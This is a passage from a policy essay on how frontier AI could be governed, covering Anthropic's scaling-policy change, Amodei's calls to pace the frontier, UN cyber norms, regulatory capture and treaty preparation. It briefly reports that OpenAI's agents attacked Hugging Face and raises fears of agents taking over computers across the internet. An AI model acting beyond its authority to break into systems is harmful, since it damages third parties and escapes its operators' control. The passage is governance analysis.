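Anthropic has already dropped one such promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Under the version that replaced it in February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported.

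The change is understandable, because a company that stops alone falls behind while its competitors carry on, and most of the risk remains. But a safeguard that applies only when a company is comfortably ahead will often not apply when competition is fiercest. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had also signed, didn't prevent the change, because they let companies change their approach if they gave reasons.

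### Amodei's two essays

Seven months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, its chief executive called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

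Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments wouldn't have to take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

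He noted that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult. Competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel, even when their purpose is safety. Lawyers are already advising AI companies on this problem, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). So even an agreement among companies may need a government's permission.

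By November, Amodei was asking for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Under his proposal, regulators could block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He wanted compliance to be mandatory, as in aviation or medicine, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, which is the same problem as the holdout in the model.

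Anthropic also put some of these ideas into practice. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period after training a new model, during which staff may not use the model for research on the next one's capabilities.

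Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of that. Anthropic may have good practical reasons to start small, but one would also expect a shorter wait from a company whose competitors don't have to wait at all. Diario TI adds that Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

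He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Like the old policy, that assurance depends on the company's own judgement, but unlike the policy, it has no written conditions that an outsider could check.

Critics have asked whether he should be setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is ahead and preparing to go public. A general slowdown could protect its lead. But a proposal can serve a company's interests and still be sensible, and a six-week delay would hurt Anthropic too. The conflict of interest is a better reason to let someone else write the thresholds than to reject the idea.

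The companies have also fallen short of the promise on evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises them for letting evaluators in but says they haven't provided full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also quotes Amodei's own statement that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

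### The UN's record on cyberattacks

Supporters of multilateral AI rules often point to the UN's work on cybersecurity. Singapore chaired a UN working group on the subject from 2021 to 2025, and Balakrishnan said this showed that countries could still find consensus. The countries did agree on a text, but an AI agreement would need more than that.

In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online. Under these norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyberattacks. They should also help a country that asks for assistance after an attack on its infrastructure, and not interfere with other countries' emergency response teams.

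On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all UN members to follow these norms, which Russia had helped to write. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

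These prominent failures don't show how often states have held back because of the norms, since nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen. The UN has no procedure for deciding whether a state has broken a norm. The norms did give governments common language for condemning attacks. The working group also created the directory of emergency contacts that an AI incident rule could use, and in 2025 it agreed to set up a permanent forum. These are modest achievements for a process that began more than twenty years ago.

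*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) reaches a similar judgement about cyber diplomacy as a whole. It credits consensus-based talks with building trust, but finds that results came slowly and enforcement was weak. It recommends checking whether existing cybersecurity rules can cover a new AI risk before writing new ones. That would save time, but Microsoft, which helps fund the authors' cyber programme, would have to follow any new rules.

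The norms would also leave a gap if states applied them to AI unchanged. A state must not *knowingly* allow attacks from its territory, but in July the American government presumably didn't know that OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, and neither did OpenAI's managers. A norm for AI would have to call on governments to supervise their developers, so that they couldn't avoid responsibility by failing to check.

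States tried to go further with the UN cybercrime convention, a binding treaty. Russia led the push for it, and the General Assembly authorized work on it in December 2019. Countries agreed on the text five years later. It requires members to outlaw certain computer-related acts and to help one another collect electronic evidence. More than sixty countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

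Human rights groups and many technology companies objected that repressive governments could use the convention to obtain data about their critics, and that it could expose honest security researchers to prosecution. Supporters answer that it contains human rights safeguards and lets countries refuse some requests. Either way, when every state has a say, so do governments that want more control over their own citizens. An AI treaty that required developers to hand over detailed user records could have the same problem.

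### Capture by companies and exclusion of poorer countries

Regulators who depend on companies for information may start to see things as the companies do, or write rules that suit them. This problem, called regulatory capture, is a serious danger in frontier AI because a few companies employ many of the experts and hold most of the evidence. Even strict rules can help these companies if smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

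The British government is already in close contact with AI companies as it prepares for its G20 presidency. Andy Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before he presented his four guardrails to parliament, according to a Politico report summarised by the Greek news site enikos.gr. It was proper to consult them, and a prime minister who didn't would be badly informed. But some British officials also imagine an initial set of standards that the companies would largely monitor themselves. If governments never got beyond that stage, the Manchester Compact would amount to self-regulation.

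Companies can still capture a multilateral process. A small delegation without its own experts may rely even more on what companies tell it. Public drafts, declared conflicts of interest and independent funding for evaluators would help in any forum.

Many governments worry more about having no influence. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, urged developing countries in September to use their existing platforms to keep others from pushing their concerns aside, Outlook India reports. But he also said international organisations that should have delivered solutions had "become a problem for us to solve".

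Poorer countries also want different things from an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues note that many of them put getting computing power, data and infrastructure ahead of regulating AI. Abecassis and colleagues warn that countries may fall behind economically and militarily if they avoid American and Chinese systems so as not to depend on them.

A treaty that contained only restrictions would offer these countries little, but promising them access to testing results, training for evaluators and help for national response teams would give them a reason to take part. Abecassis and colleagues go further, proposing that mid-sized economies pool their chips, researchers and data to build their own frontier models. That could reduce dependence, but it would also add another host whose agreement the others would need.

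### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits will overcome these conflicts of interest. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis makes the consequences of inaction too severe. They cite the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry attacks, each of which led governments to strengthen rules or institutions. They think governments should prepare for an AI crisis.

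Chernobyl supports the argument for preparing international rules before a crisis. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had agreed on conventions on early notification and emergency assistance. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on what countries should report. The broader Convention on Nuclear Safety was more difficult to agree on and took until 1994, even after the disaster.

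This kind of evidence can exaggerate how often crises produce agreements, because it includes only crises that were followed by one. The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people, yet the global response was disjointed, as Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge. Governments have also acted before a disaster. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had put one there.

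The events of 2026 offer a small test of the Chatham House paper, which came out in March, four months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack and the other break-ins helped to produce several declarations, and the incident channel and the White House Accord followed within months. The break-ins didn't produce a binding international rule. Perhaps the damage was too small. Or the obstacles may be as strong as Wilkinson and colleagues think, and a worse incident might lead governments to accuse each other instead of cooperating, particularly if nobody knew at first whose agents were responsible.

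Whichever explanation is right, they recommend drafting treaty texts in advance, giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and preparing ways to shut models down. Some existing bodies could also act without waiting for all states to agree. Chatham House gives the example of the Financial Stability Board, whose arrangements for financial crises could extend to one caused by AI. These preparations cost little compared with a serious incident, and governments could use most of them even if no crisis occurs.

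### Combining the channels

No single channel has both the authority and the knowledge to do everything, so a workable system would probably divide the tasks. A military hotline is best left to Washington and Beijing, since other countries could add little to it. National response teams, rather than Washington and Beijing, should decide how an agency in Canberra or Nairobi learns about a break-in, and they can do so without a summit. AI safety institutes can develop common tests, and companies can try out safeguards before governments require them.

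A wider group of states would have two jobs that the companies and the two states hosting them do badly. It could put pressure on the host states when a deal between them would be too weak, and it could give countries without frontier AI developers a say in what counts as an acceptable risk.

Rules made through one channel can also hinder rules made through another. If the United States and China agreed on a lenient test, other countries might find it hard to insist on a stricter one. Companies could cite the White House Accord to argue against passing a law. A government can reduce that danger by giving a voluntary measure an end date, after which it either becomes compulsory or lapses.

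Starting with a small group is often quicker, and the group can grow. The Council of Europe opened its cybercrime convention for signature in Budapest in 2001. The United States signed it, and about 80 countries have since joined. But Russia never did, and India has long objected that it had no part in drafting the text. Russia then promoted the rival UN convention. A group that wants China or India to join an AI agreement later would do well to involve them before it finishes the text.

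Britain is attempting something like this, with a plan that one senior figure familiar with the government's discussions described to Politico as almost a "coalition of the willing". In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead on guardrails through the G20 but needs the support of the United States and China. Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, expects officials to settle the outline of the 2027 summit agreement in meetings between December and March. Britain therefore has only a few months to explain its plan, and a member of Burnham's party complained to Politico that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted.
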